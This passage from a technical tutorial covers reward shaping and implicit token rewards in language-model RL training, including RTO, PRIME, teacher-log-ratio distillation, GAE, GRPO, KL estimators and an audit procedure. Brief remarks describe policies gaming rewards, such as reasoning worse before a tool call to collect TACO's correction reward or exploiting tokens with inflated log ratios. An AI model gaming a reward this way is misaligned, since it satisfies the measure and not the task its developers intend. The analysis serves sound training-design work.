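The implicit reward can be reused in a new run that starts from a different model and measures its KL penalty from there. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each token's implicit reward is r + V*(next state) − V*(state), where V* is the soft value under the old reference model. The new run would have different soft values, but the shaping theorem only requires a potential that is a function of the state and is zero for complete responses. The old V* meets both conditions, so it is a valid potential in the new run.

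With the outcome reward and the reference model that writes A with probability 1/4, the optimal probabilities were 0.3 for AC, 0.1 for AD, and 0.3 each for BC and BD. With the implicit rewards from the uniform reference, the token weights at the prompt are 1/4 · 4/3 = 1/3 for A and 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2 for B, so A has probability 0.4. After A, the model still writes C with probability 3/4, which gives AC a probability of 0.3. The other three responses also have the same probabilities as under the outcome reward.

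The log ratio must still use the old reference model as its denominator. If it is recomputed with the new reference and the weights stay equal, the new reference cancels and the optimum is π_DPO again. Training on the ratio also avoids the error in proxy tuning, because the training run accounts for the soft values under the new reference.

Among other things, the transfer requires both runs to use the same tokenizer, because the states and actions in the identity are tokens. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, give a shared tokenizer as the condition for starting a reward model from a given language model. With different tokenizers, a developer can still compute the log ratio of a whole response, or of a step whose boundaries match in both, but loses the token-level detail.

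An inexact reward can also do much more damage under the new reference than under the old one. Suppose the old reference writes B only 1% of the time, and the learned implicit reward is 1 too high for BD. The error raises the probability of BD only from 0.25% to 0.75%. Under the new reference, which writes B 75% of the time, the same error raises BD from 30% to 56% and lowers AC from 30% to 19%.

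Preference data usually contains few of the responses that the old reference rarely generated, so the reward is least reliable on those responses, where training with the new reference may depend on it. The same problem can arise within a single run, because the policy drifts towards text that was rare in the reward model's training data.

### Reinforced token optimization

Zhong and colleagues built a training method on these rewards and called it reinforced token optimization (RTO). They train a DPO model on preference pairs, then go back to the model from before preference training and run PPO on it. Every token earns

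β₁ log(π_DPO/π_ref) − β₂ log(π/π_ref),

and the last token also earns β₃ times the score of a separate reward model for the whole response. They set β₁ = 0.05, β₂ = 0.01 and β₃ = 1, and trained the DPO model with a β of 0.1. According to Zhong and colleagues, the response-level score helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

With these weights, the preferences count one and a half times. If the DPO model is exact, its log ratio is R/0.1 minus a constant, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.5R plus a constant. The separate reward model was trained on the same preferences and adds another R. The run therefore optimizes 1.5R with a KL weight of 0.01, which is equivalent to optimizing R with a weight of about 0.0067. Ordinary PPO in the same comparison used a weight of 0.01. Both runs normalized their rewards, so the true difference in effective β may be larger or smaller.

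The experiments used Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, and on Arena-Hard, adjusted for style.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model | 25.5 | 14.5 |
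| PPO on a response-level reward | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on the first benchmark and 4.1 on the second. It also beat the DPO model that supplied its token rewards, by 9.6 and 7.1 points, so training on those rewards did not just reproduce the DPO model. It beat SimPO by only 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.

A second experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to DPO's in 61% of comparisons and to PPO's in 67%. Each figure is based on 100 summaries. The PPO model was a weak baseline, since it won only 41% of its comparisons with the model it started from.

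### PRIME

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, trains the reward model during the run on the policy's own answers instead of a fixed set of preferences. The policy, the reward model π_φ and the reference π_ref all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. Each iteration has five steps.

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, four in the main experiments.
2. A program grades them. A mathematics answer gets 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and a program gets the share of tests it passes.
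3. A filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The reward model assigns each token β log(π_φ/π_ref), with β = 0.05, and takes a cross-entropy step towards predicting the grades.
5. The policy takes a PPO step on the sum of the outcome reward and the implicit rewards.

Cui and colleagues set PRIME's KL coefficient to zero in all experiments, so the reference model affects only the reward. In the formula above, the exponent goes to infinity as β₂ goes to 0, so the optimal policy produces only the responses with the highest total reward. If the implicit reward were exact, those would be the correct responses, and adding it to the outcome reward would do no harm. If it is inexact, the log ratio determines which of several correct responses the policy produces, and a large enough error can make it produce a wrong one.

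The reward also changes from one iteration to the next, so the run has no fixed optimum. At the start, π_φ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and only the grades change the policy. The credit formula also subtracts the average implicit reward of the other responses from every token. This acts as a small per-token bonus or penalty, so the credit can depend on length.

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a short round of fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

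| Model | Training steps | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 28.8 |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only run in 40% of the steps. Each step took longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so overall it needed about half the time. It still led by 3.7 points when Cui and colleagues trained for 800 steps, and by 4.4 points when they sampled 16 responses per prompt. Adding the implicit rewards also improved REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO.

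The average hides some noise in the individual benchmark scores. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, PRIME scored 20.0, 13.3, 20.0, 16.7 and 26.7% at successive checkpoints, a range of four problems. According to the abstract, the final model surpasses Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, but Qwen is slightly ahead on MATH-500 in the results, at 79.8% against 79.2%.

### Distilling a teacher's log ratio

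In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The usual method trains the student on text that the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher provides its probability for each token. Training minimizes KL(π‖π_T), where π is the student and π_T is the teacher.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, point out that this is the equal-weights case of training on implicit rewards. For any reference model,

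−KL(π‖π_T) = E_π[log(π_T(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The right-hand side is a KL-penalized objective with the teacher's log ratio as reward and both weights equal to 1. Its optimum is the teacher, even if the teacher did not start from π_ref or the two models differ in size.

Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor λ, which plays the role of β₁/β₂. Their optimum satisfies

log π(y) = log π_T(y) + (λ − 1)(log π_T(y) − log π_ref(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

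A λ below 1 gives a mixture of the reference and the teacher. A λ above 1 continues past the teacher, away from the reference, and this case is called ExOPD. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), which uses ExOPD as a baseline with λ = 1.25, writes it as ordinary on-policy distillation plus a reward of 0.25 log(π_T/π_ref) per token.

The experiments tested λ from 0 to 1.5. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teachers were copies of it trained with GRPO, one on mathematics and one on programming. For λ between 0 and 1, both accuracy and response length rose steadily from the student's starting level to the teacher's, as the formula predicts.

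| Model | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

At λ = 1.25, the student beat its teacher in both subjects, but at λ = 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. If the teacher is soft-optimal for correctness at some β, λ = 1.25 gives the soft-optimal policy at 0.8β, which is correct more often. But a real teacher's log ratio also contains incidental effects of its training, and a larger λ amplifies them. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student at λ = 1.5 exploits tokens with excessively large log ratios. Responses also got longer as λ rose.

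They also checked whether the teacher had stopped training too early. Another 100 steps of GRPO raised its mathematics score from 46.0 to 46.9, still below the 48.0 that ExOPD reached in 50 steps. Under exact mirror descent, raising λ to 1.25 should produce the same policy as training the teacher for a quarter more steps. But the comparison does not show that 100 more steps moved the teacher as far as ExOPD moved the student.

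*D²-OPD* (2026) notes that the distance from the teacher depends on the size of the log ratios as well as on the coefficient λ. The same λ can have a mild effect when the teacher is close to its reference and an extreme one when it is far away.

Current implementations use a discount factor of zero, so the update for a token includes only that token's own reward and penalty. At λ = 1 this does not change the optimum, because the implicit reward has a soft value of zero in every state. At any other λ some soft values are nonzero, and leaving them out changes the optimum. For λ = 2 in the tree, the optimal policy under this update writes AC with probability 0.72, AD with 0.08, and BC and BD with 0.10 each. With full returns, it writes AC with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.083.

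The choice of reference matters only when λ differs from 1, and in that case it matters a lot if the student and the teacher come from different models. Suppose the teacher in the tree started from the uniform model and writes the four responses with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, while the student starts from the model that writes A with probability 1/4. There are three natural ways to set up the run.

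| Denominator of the reward | KL penalty measured from | λ | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's starting model | Student's starting model | 2 | 0.844 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Teacher's starting model | Teacher's starting model | 2 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Teacher's starting model | Student's starting model | 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

With the student's starting model in both places, AD is three times as likely as BC, although the teacher treats them alike. This happens because the student's starting model wrote BC more often, and extrapolation moves probability away from outputs the reference favors. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend using the teacher's own starting model as the reference, which they call reward correction. When they distilled their 4-billion-parameter teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, reward correction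 consistently improved on ExOPD with the student's starting model as the reference. However, it requires more computation and access to the teacher's starting model.

The last row is the earlier transfer calculation. *D²-OPD* describes one such method, Direct-OPD, which rewards each token with the teacher's shift from the teacher's starting model and anchors the penalty at a different model. The student then learns what the teacher's training changed and otherwise keeps its own behavior.

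### Where the reported gains can come from

An exact implicit reward at matched weights does not change the optimum, so any improvement must come from a change in the objective or from training that gets closer to the optimum. A sweep over λ changes only the effective β, because the reward model, data and algorithm stay the same. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics runs, the change in effective β accounts for the 1.5-point difference between λ = 1 and λ = 1.25.

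RTO changes several things at once, so Zhong and colleagues ran three variants to separate their effects. Two variants move the same rewards to different tokens. The third subtracts the sum of the implicit rewards at the last token, so the response's total reward is the reward model's score alone.

| Variant | Total reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at every token (RTO) | score + implicit total | 27.0 | 20.3 |
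| Rewards at the end of each sentence | score + implicit total | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| All rewards at the last token | score + implicit total | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Implicit total deducted at the end | score only | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The top three variants have the same optimum, yet their scores differ by up to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard, so at least two of them must have stopped short of it. Earlier rewards brought the policy closer to good answers in the same number of steps. The last variant does about as well as RTO, so the extra reward, and the lower effective β that comes with it, explain little of the gain. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that the implicit rewards help mainly as shaping.

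They also offer a theoretical reason why token rewards make learning easier. Consider a learner that must find the response a strong model makes most probable, with A possible tokens at each of H positions. If the only feedback is a score for the whole response, the learner must try all A^H responses in the worst case. If each token's reward is instead the log of its probability under the strong model, the running total can never rise. The learner can therefore drop a partial response and all its continuations once its total falls below that of a complete response it has already found. Implicit rewards can be positive, so the running total can recover, and this pruning argument does not apply to them directly.

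Cui and colleagues' ablation points the other way. They compared two uses of the implicit reward model, both with full returns and no discount. Let v be the running total of implicit rewards. When v serves as a baseline, the credit for a token is

R(y) − v(text before the token).

When the implicit rewards count as rewards, the credit is

R(y) + v(y) − v(text before the token).

The first formula is potential-based shaping, and its returns match those of Zhong and colleagues' variant with the deduction. The second adds only v(y), the implicit total of the finished response. In PRIME, the model learned much faster with the second formula and reached a higher final training reward. That gain came from adding v(y), which changes the objective, and shaping alone contributed little.

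The two results can both be right. With full returns, subtracting a function of the earlier text only reduces the noise in the update. Zhong and colleagues estimated credit with a learned value model and gave less weight to distant rewards, so a reward at a nearby token could speed up learning. Their implicit rewards also came from a finished DPO model, while those in PRIME began at zero. In PRIME, v(y) can also rank two solutions that are both correct or both wrong, which the grader cannot do.

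Fresh samples are another possible cause, since DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Cui and colleagues tested this by training a reward model on 500,000 extra examples and then freezing it. Its accuracy at telling right from wrong answers started high but fell as the policy moved away from those examples. Updating the same model on the policy's new answers reversed the decline and led to a better policy. The best results came from a reward model that started as a copy of the policy and learned only from samples generated during the run, which suggests that matching the policy's current output mattered more than the amount of data.

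Distillation gives a rougher comparison. With Qwen3-30B as the teacher, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 23.1% in mathematics when trained on its own text and 13.5% when trained on the teacher's. A student with 4 billion parameters scored 42.6% and 35.1%. The two methods also minimize different KL divergences, so a student too small to copy the teacher exactly learns a different policy under each. To attribute the gap to fresh samples alone, a developer would have to keep the on-policy loss and vary only the age of the student's samples.

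## Checking that the optimizer keeps the invariance

The shaping theorem compares the optimal policies with and without shaping. A real run stops before it reaches the optimal policy, and it estimates credit from a few samples, often with a learned value model. A potential with the right form can therefore still change the model that training produces.

### Credit from a learned value model

PPO trains a value model V to predict the remaining reward from each state, and combines its predictions with the actual rewards. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It computes a one-step error for each token,

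δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and gives token t the credit δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. A low λ relies mostly on the value model, and λ = 1 relies on the rewards that the response actually earned.

Take a response of two tokens with γ = 1, where s₀ is the prompt and s₁ the text after the first token. Without shaping, the first token's credit is

r₁ + λr₂ + (1 − λ)V(s₁) − V(s₀).

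Shaping adds Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the first reward and −Φ(s₁) to the second, so the credit becomes

r₁ + λr₂ + (1 − λ)[V(s₁) + Φ(s₁)] − V(s₀) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the prompt is the same for every response. The potential of s₁ depends on which token the model wrote, and it enters the advantage estimate with weight 1 − λ. It drops out at λ = 1. It also drops out at any λ if the value model has learned the shaped values, because its prediction for s₁ is then lower by exactly Φ(s₁). The potential of s₁ therefore distorts the estimate only when λ < 1 and the value model has not yet learned the shaped values.

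In the four-response tree, suppose the value model still predicts 0 everywhere and Φ(A) = 0.631. At λ = 0.95, the potential adds only 0.032 to the credit for A. The potential matters far more in a long response. The potential k tokens ahead has weight (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), so at λ = 0.95 the next 20 tokens get 64% of the total weight, while an outcome reward 500 tokens away has weight about 7 · 10⁻¹². Until the value model improves, the potential alone determines the credit of early tokens there.

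That helps if the potential is a good estimate of the remaining reward, since it can then stand in for the value model. If it is a poor estimate, the average potential along the responses rises while accuracy stays flat, and the effect weakens as λ approaches 1. Setting λ = 1 removes the bias but makes credit noisier. This is always possible for text, because the whole response exists before the update. *Length Value Model* found λ = 1 best for training its length predictor for the same reason. A developer can also train the value model on shaped returns for a while before updating the policy.

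Subtracting Φ from the value model's output cancels the shaping exactly at every λ, but it also removes any benefit. Shaping is nearly the same as using Φ as the value model's starting guess. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the two as fully equivalent under nonlinear function approximation, such as with neural networks. A gradient step on a network changes its predictions for many states at once, so a network that starts from the potential may learn differently from one that has to learn it.

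### Methods that use only the response total

GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average total reward from each response's total, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. With one sample of each response in the tree, the totals are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.73 for AC and −0.58 for the others. Exact shaping with a potential of 1/4 at the prompt lowers every total by 1/4, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

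An exact potential therefore has no effect in GRPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that in KL-regularized training, the gradient is small when a prompt's rewards have little variance. Exact shaping doesn't change that variance, so it cannot strengthen a gradient computed only from total rewards. If adding a supposed potential to a GRPO run changes the learning curve by more than the usual variation between runs, the added rewards have different totals for different responses to the same prompt.

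*TACO*, for example, counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so its reward for a tool call, the change in correctness Δ, ranges from −2 to 2. A complete potential-based reward would also include the change during the reasoning before the call and a deduction at the end of the response. Without those terms, the total is Δ. The appendix partly acknowledges this, noting that the method applies its reward to whole responses under group normalization, not as an exact reward per step.

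Suppose all eight responses in a group end correctly, but four of them had the wrong answer before the tool call. Those four have Δ = 2 and the others have Δ = 0. The accuracy rewards are all equal and produce no update, while the normalized Δ is +1 for the responses that were wrong at first and −1 for those that were right all along. *TACO* applies this signal to the whole response, including the reasoning that led to the wrong first answer. The signal has a weight of only 0.15 and is meant to reward useful calls, but a policy can also earn this reward by reasoning worse before the call.

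The normalization also removes the size of the signal. If one response in eight has a nonzero Δ, it gets the same advantage whether Δ is 1 or 2. If an exact potential were normalized separately, the division would amplify rounding errors to full weight.

On five benchmarks, *TACO* averaged 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for a variant that added the two correctness scores instead of subtracting them. The variant's reward rose fastest early in training and then fell behind ordinary GRPO, because writing the answer early raised both scores. Subtraction is the better design, but invariance cannot explain the gain, since an invariant reward would have had no effect.

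*PhysEDA* (2026), which trains a policy to place components in an electronic layout, proves the theorem and then describes its shaping correction as depending only on the final layout. The baseline cancels the prompt-level constant, as the paper says, but not a term that varies with the final layout. Such a term favours some layouts over others unless the code sets the last potential to zero.

To learn faster from an exact potential, a developer has to credit each token with the rewards that follow it, as PPO does, instead of giving every token the total. If the shaped and original reward totals differ on purpose, the run has a new objective, and the paper or model documentation should describe it as one.

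### Constants that differ between prompts

Even exact shaping adds −Φ(prompt) to the total reward of every response, and this offset differs between prompts. It doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can change a PPO update. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO responds differently to reward functions that contain identical preference information, and attributed this to the need to calibrate the reward scale.

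Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of the responses add up to 1. But a batch contains only a few responses per prompt, so the constant may not cancel. If the rewards for one prompt are all 10 higher and the value model has not learned this, every sampled response gets high credit, and the update reinforces wrong answers along with right ones. If the rewards for a second prompt are all 3 lower, the update discourages right answers along with wrong ones. Standardizing the credit across the batch also weakens the useful signal. With these two prompts, the offsets alone have a standard deviation of 6.5, so a gap of 1 between a right and a wrong answer shrinks to 0.15.

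The symptoms are a large value-model error early in training and slow progress that improves once the error falls. Wu and colleagues removed the cause by training on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Later methods routinely cancel it by subtracting an average reward. GRPO uses the group's average, and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline uses the average of the other responses to the prompt. In a PPO run, the developer can set the potential of the prompt itself to zero, which the theorem allows, so that each shaping total is exactly zero.

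### Clipped, centred and rescaled rewards

Training libraries often process rewards before the optimizer uses them. Clipping individual step rewards breaks the cancellation, as the earlier example with limits of ±0.5 showed. The error is easy to miss when the clipping limits are a library default and the developer logs the rewards before clipping.

Centring rewards can shorten responses. Suppose responses average 500 tokens and half are correct, so the average reward per token is 0.001. Subtracting that average from every token's reward imposes a penalty of 0.001 per token. In the simple stopping model used earlier, this penalty cuts the average length from 500 tokens to 46 at β = 0.05. If accuracy stayed at one half, the average reward per token would then rise to 0.011, and so would the penalty. Subtracting a constant from every token's *credit* is safe on average, because credit does not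 accumulate over later tokens.

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation changes the effective β, and shaping changes the standard deviation. For responses from the reference model in the tree, the standard deviation of the token rewards is 0.331 with the outcome reward alone and 0.388 with the potential of 0.631 after A. If β is set so that the unshaped run reaches the usual optimum, the shaped run behaves as if β were 17% higher, and the probability of AC falls from 0.500 to 0.459. The potential is exact, and the scaling causes the entire change.

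The code can easily fix this by computing the scale from the outcome reward only, or by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before scaling, so that the reward and the penalty shrink by the same factor. In affected runs, the KL distance from the reference model is different with shaping than without it, even though shaping changes the total reward of every response by the same constant.

### Potentials that change during training

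Many potentials come from a network that keeps learning. Müller and Kudenko retrain theirs throughout the run and state that the guarantee still holds, citing a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko. *Length Value Model* warns that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy, and advises training the potential first and then freezing it. Its argument is that the reward would keep changing, but no reinforcement learning run supports the warning.

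The 2012 proof covers rewards of the form γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t is the time at which the agent reaches s. The potential may change between steps, but the value of Φ added when the agent reaches a state must be the value subtracted when it leaves, so that the intermediate terms still cancel in the discounted sum.

For text, this condition is easy to meet because the code scores all states of a finished response with one version of the potential, so the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(prompt) for that version. The condition fails when the code mixes versions. Suppose a worker gives a shaping reward of 0.631 for reaching A, the potential network then updates, and a second worker subtracts only 0.5 at the next token. Every response that starts with A keeps an extra 0.131. If this happened consistently, the optimal probability of AC would rise from 0.500 to 0.523. Müller and Kudenko avoid the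 problem by recomputing all stored shaping rewards after each retraining.

The warning is correct for the value model. Suppose the value model has learned the shaped values for the old potential when the potential changes. If λ is below 1, the credit for a token then includes an error equal to 1 − λ times the change in the potential of the state the token leads to. If the potential keeps changing, so does this error. *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) states that, in algorithms that estimate Q-values, the Q-values are not guaranteed to converge if the potential does not converge.

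The proof shows that the optimal policy stays the same, but relearning the potential can still affect how training reaches it. With full returns and a single version of the potential for each response, relearning adds noise but no bias. With λ below 1, it is safer to freeze the potential or update it rarely. Periodic jumps in the value model's error that coincide with the updates are a sign that the updates are causing problems.

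Invariance can fail when a dynamic potential also depends on the action. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* reports that a 2015 method of this kind came with a proof of invariance, but that a 2022 paper showed it preserves the optimality of only the first action in an episode, so later actions could be suboptimal.

### The KL penalty as a reward or as a loss

The KL penalty is also an estimate, computed from sampled tokens. Training code can subtract this estimate from each token's reward, as PPO implementations for RLHF do, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that developers should judge these choices by the gradients they produce as well as by how well they estimate the divergence.

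Write x for the policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the reference model's. The two common estimates are

K1 = log x and K3 = log x + 1/x − 1.

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to the KL divergence, and K3 usually varies less. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that their gradients differ. Only K1 used as a reward gives the gradient of the KL penalty on the whole response.

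K1 used as a loss has an average gradient of zero, so it does not act as a penalty. K3 used as a loss penalizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), at each token, instead of the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). The forward KL penalizes the policy for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. K3 used as a reward gives the correct gradient plus a term that increases the forward KL with the same weight. The forward KL has no upper limit, so that term can push the policy away from the reference model indefinitely.

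A third group of estimates corrects the loss version. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), an estimate called k3+ keeps the value of K3 but takes its gradient from half the square of log x. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies K3 by a probability ratio whose value is 1, so it changes only the gradient. Both give the correct gradient for the KL of the current token, but not for the penalties on later tokens.

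The table gives the policy at which exact updates come to rest in the tree, with β = 0.910.

| Estimate | Used as | Penalty in effect | AC | AD | BC and BD, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | KL of the whole response | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| k3+ or similar | loss | KL of the current token | 0.521 | 0.174 | 0.152 |
| K3 | loss | forward KL of the current token | 0.486 | 0.188 | 0.163 |
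| K1 | loss | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 | reward | KL minus forward KL | no stable mixture | | |

Shaping changes none of these rows when the credit uses full returns. The rows differ in the optimum that shaping preserves, and therefore in how much damage an inexact step reward can do. For a single choice between two tokens that the reference model writes equally often, at β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward token 7.4 times as likely as the other under the ordinary KL penalty, but only 4.2 times as likely under K3 as a loss. With a difference of 1, the ratios are about 485 million and 40. The reweighting factor therefore overstates the shift in a GRPO run that uses K3 as a loss.

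GRPO adds a complication because it divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation σ but doesn't scale the penalty in the loss. The penalty's effective weight, in units of the original reward, is βσ. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, σ is 0.5, and if seven in eight are correct, σ is 0.33. The penalty therefore weakens on a prompt as the model comes close to solving it.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark with β between 0.05 and 1. Using K3 as a reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, which is consistent with the lack of a stable point. Using K1 as a loss should have given the same results as training without a penalty, but several runs became unstable, and Llama was stable only at β = 0.1. They suggest that the K1 term adds noise even though its average is zero.

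The other two versions trained stably, and K1 as a reward did better. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage over K3 as a loss averaged 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions for Qwen, and 15.9% and 3.7% for Llama. Part of this advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty, because using the same β does not make the two penalties equally strong. K3 as a loss resists near-certain choices much more, and both versions did better at lower β.

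*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that the AlpacaFarm implementation of RLHF sets negative KL estimates to zero, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate. If the code does this token by token and uses K1 as a reward, a token that the policy writes less often than the reference model no longer gets a compensating bonus. In the tree, C after A then has a net reward of at least 1 − 0.631 = 0.369 while D has 0, so exact updates push the probability of C from 3/4 towards 1.

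All of this assumes that the current policy generates the responses. When generation runs in parallel with training, a slightly older policy generates them, and none of the four combinations that Shah and colleagues studied has the exact gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, examine what weighting each variant needs in this case. For the KL of single tokens, Shah and colleagues report that the solution is to multiply each token's estimate by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. For whole responses, the corresponding weight is the product of these ratios over all tokens, which varies too much to be useful. In Shah and colleagues' tests with old samples, K1 as a reward and K3 as a loss remained stable, while runs without a penalty did not.

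If the KL term is wrong, the policy's distance from the reference model does not respond to β as expected. Doubling β and every reward together is a quick check. If K1 is a reward and nothing else is rescaled, the optimum should stay the same. If the KL term is in the loss and the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, doubling the rewards has no effect, so the doubled β moves the policy closer to the reference model.

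### An audit in four steps

1. **Log the total shaping reward of each response.** Record the step rewards as the optimizer receives them, after clipping, centring and scaling, and add them up with the run's own discount factor. Leave out the outcome reward and the KL penalty. In code that uses GRPO, log the number that enters the group average.

2. **Measure the spread of the totals within each prompt.** Sample at least eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and include some that reached the length limit. Exact shaping gives a spread of zero up to rounding. If it is larger, plot the totals against length, because a wrong discount factor or a subtracted average produces a trend with length. For prompts whose tool calls return random outputs, compare average totals instead.

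3. **Convert the spread into a reweighting factor.** This is exp(spread/β), with β in the same units as the logged rewards. When the shaping code in the tree uses γ = 0.9 by mistake, the totals differ by 0.063. The factor is 1.07 at the example's β and 3.5 at β = 0.05. A spread of 0.001 at β = 0.05 gives 1.02, which few developers would notice. If β is zero, no spread is small enough to ignore.

4. **Compare runs with shaping on and off at convergence.** Keep the seeds, β and all other settings the same, and train until both the reward and the KL distance have levelled off. Compare response length, entropy and the mix of solutions as well as accuracy, since a large shift among correct answers leaves accuracy unchanged.

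If the spread is zero but the runs still differ after convergence, the cause is in the optimizer. The possible causes can be separated by repeating the shaped run with λ = 1, then with a frozen potential, and then without reward scaling. If the gap closes as training continues, the runs differ only in speed. Without a regularizer, two runs can settle on different mixtures of correct responses even when nothing is wrong, so the comparison needs several unshaped runs to show how much those runs vary.
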